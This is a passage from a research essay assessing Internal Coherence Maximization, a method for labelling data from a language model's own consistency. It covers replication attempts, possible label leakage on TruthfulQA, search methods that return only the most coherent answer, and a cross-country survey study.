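The existing labels are correct answers except on Alpaca, where they are individual people's judgments. ICM nearly matched the correct labels and beat the human ones, but the small spread in accuracy across its runs doesn't show that they reached the same labeling. On Alpaca, two models could each be 68 percent accurate and still disagree on most of the data. The spread would be even less informative if the runs repeated only the training, not the search.

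Shrivastava and colleagues also found that the TruthfulQA figure may be too high. Each question has several candidate answers, and the consistency check uses information about which of them share the same correct label. One obviously wrong answer can therefore reveal the labels of others.

They had trouble reproducing ICM with the official code and the original settings. On Alpaca, label accuracy rose to about 75 percent, then fell to about 46 percent before the search had labeled all 256 examples. On the gender task, it reached about 65 percent and fell to about 60. The search may have moved from one coherent labeling to another or just broken down, and we can't tell which from accuracy alone. A small unofficial attempt, mychiffonn's *Replication of Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM)*, got 56 to 60 percent over four runs on 100 TruthfulQA examples, but it left out the step that fixes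 contradictions.

Simpler methods provide some evidence that these datasets have one dominant candidate. On mathematics and Alpaca, Shrivastava and colleagues removed contradictions from the model's unaided predictions, trained on the rest, and nearly matched training on correct labels. When several different methods approach the same accuracy ceiling, they have probably found much the same feature. But the team warns that such methods may fail where people hold consistent, salient and wrong beliefs, the situation Burns worried about.

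### What a single answer leaves out

Canavan and colleagues compared the LIAR labels with only two properties, so this test could reveal at most one rival to truth. A method that followed a third property would appear to have failed. The count of two for LIAR is therefore a minimum, as is the count for Civil Comments.

A search that reports only its best answer reveals even less. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (Qiu, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) defines coherence as the log of the joint probability of a set of answers, which is closely related to ICM's score. In one of its examples, a model predicts which sauces someone uses on burgers and fries. Mayonnaise on both has a probability of 30 percent, and four other combinations, such as mustard on burgers and ketchup on fries, have 17.5 percent each. A search for the most coherent answers returns mayonnaise on both, although the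 other four combinations together have a 70 percent probability.

Drawing samples in proportion to probability would reveal all five combinations, but search methods usually sharpen the probabilities to get closer to the maximum. If we raise each probability to the tenth power and rescale, mayonnaise on both foods gets 98 percent, and the other combinations rarely appear in the samples. A search that changes one answer at a time will also rarely get from mustard and ketchup to mayonnaise on both foods, because mayonnaise on only one of them has almost no probability. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that a search can get stuck in a narrow region in this way, and they limit the sharpening and stop early to reduce the risk.

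In *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment*, Mahbub, Pei and Feng (2026) used ICM to label answers to the same survey questions separately for 13 countries, naming the country each time. For each country, they kept the highest-scoring labels from several random starts. Models given examples with these labels predicted each country's most common answer to new questions with 71.7 percent accuracy on average, compared with 71.2 percent when the examples had correct labels. This supports Farquhar and colleagues' view that models can represent the opinions of many groups, at least when the prompt names them. It doesn't show how many of those opinions would compete with truth when the prompt doesn't name a group.

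For the three countries where ICM did worst, Mahbub and colleagues then fixed four labels per country to the correct answers and searched again. They chose the questions whose labels the model had predicted least well from the rest. Coherence fell in all three cases but accuracy rose, for Nigeria by 33 percentage points to 70 percent. The first search had therefore found a more coherent but less accurate labeling, and the error could not be detected from its score. Fixing four randomly chosen labels instead raised Nigeria's accuracy to only 42 percent.
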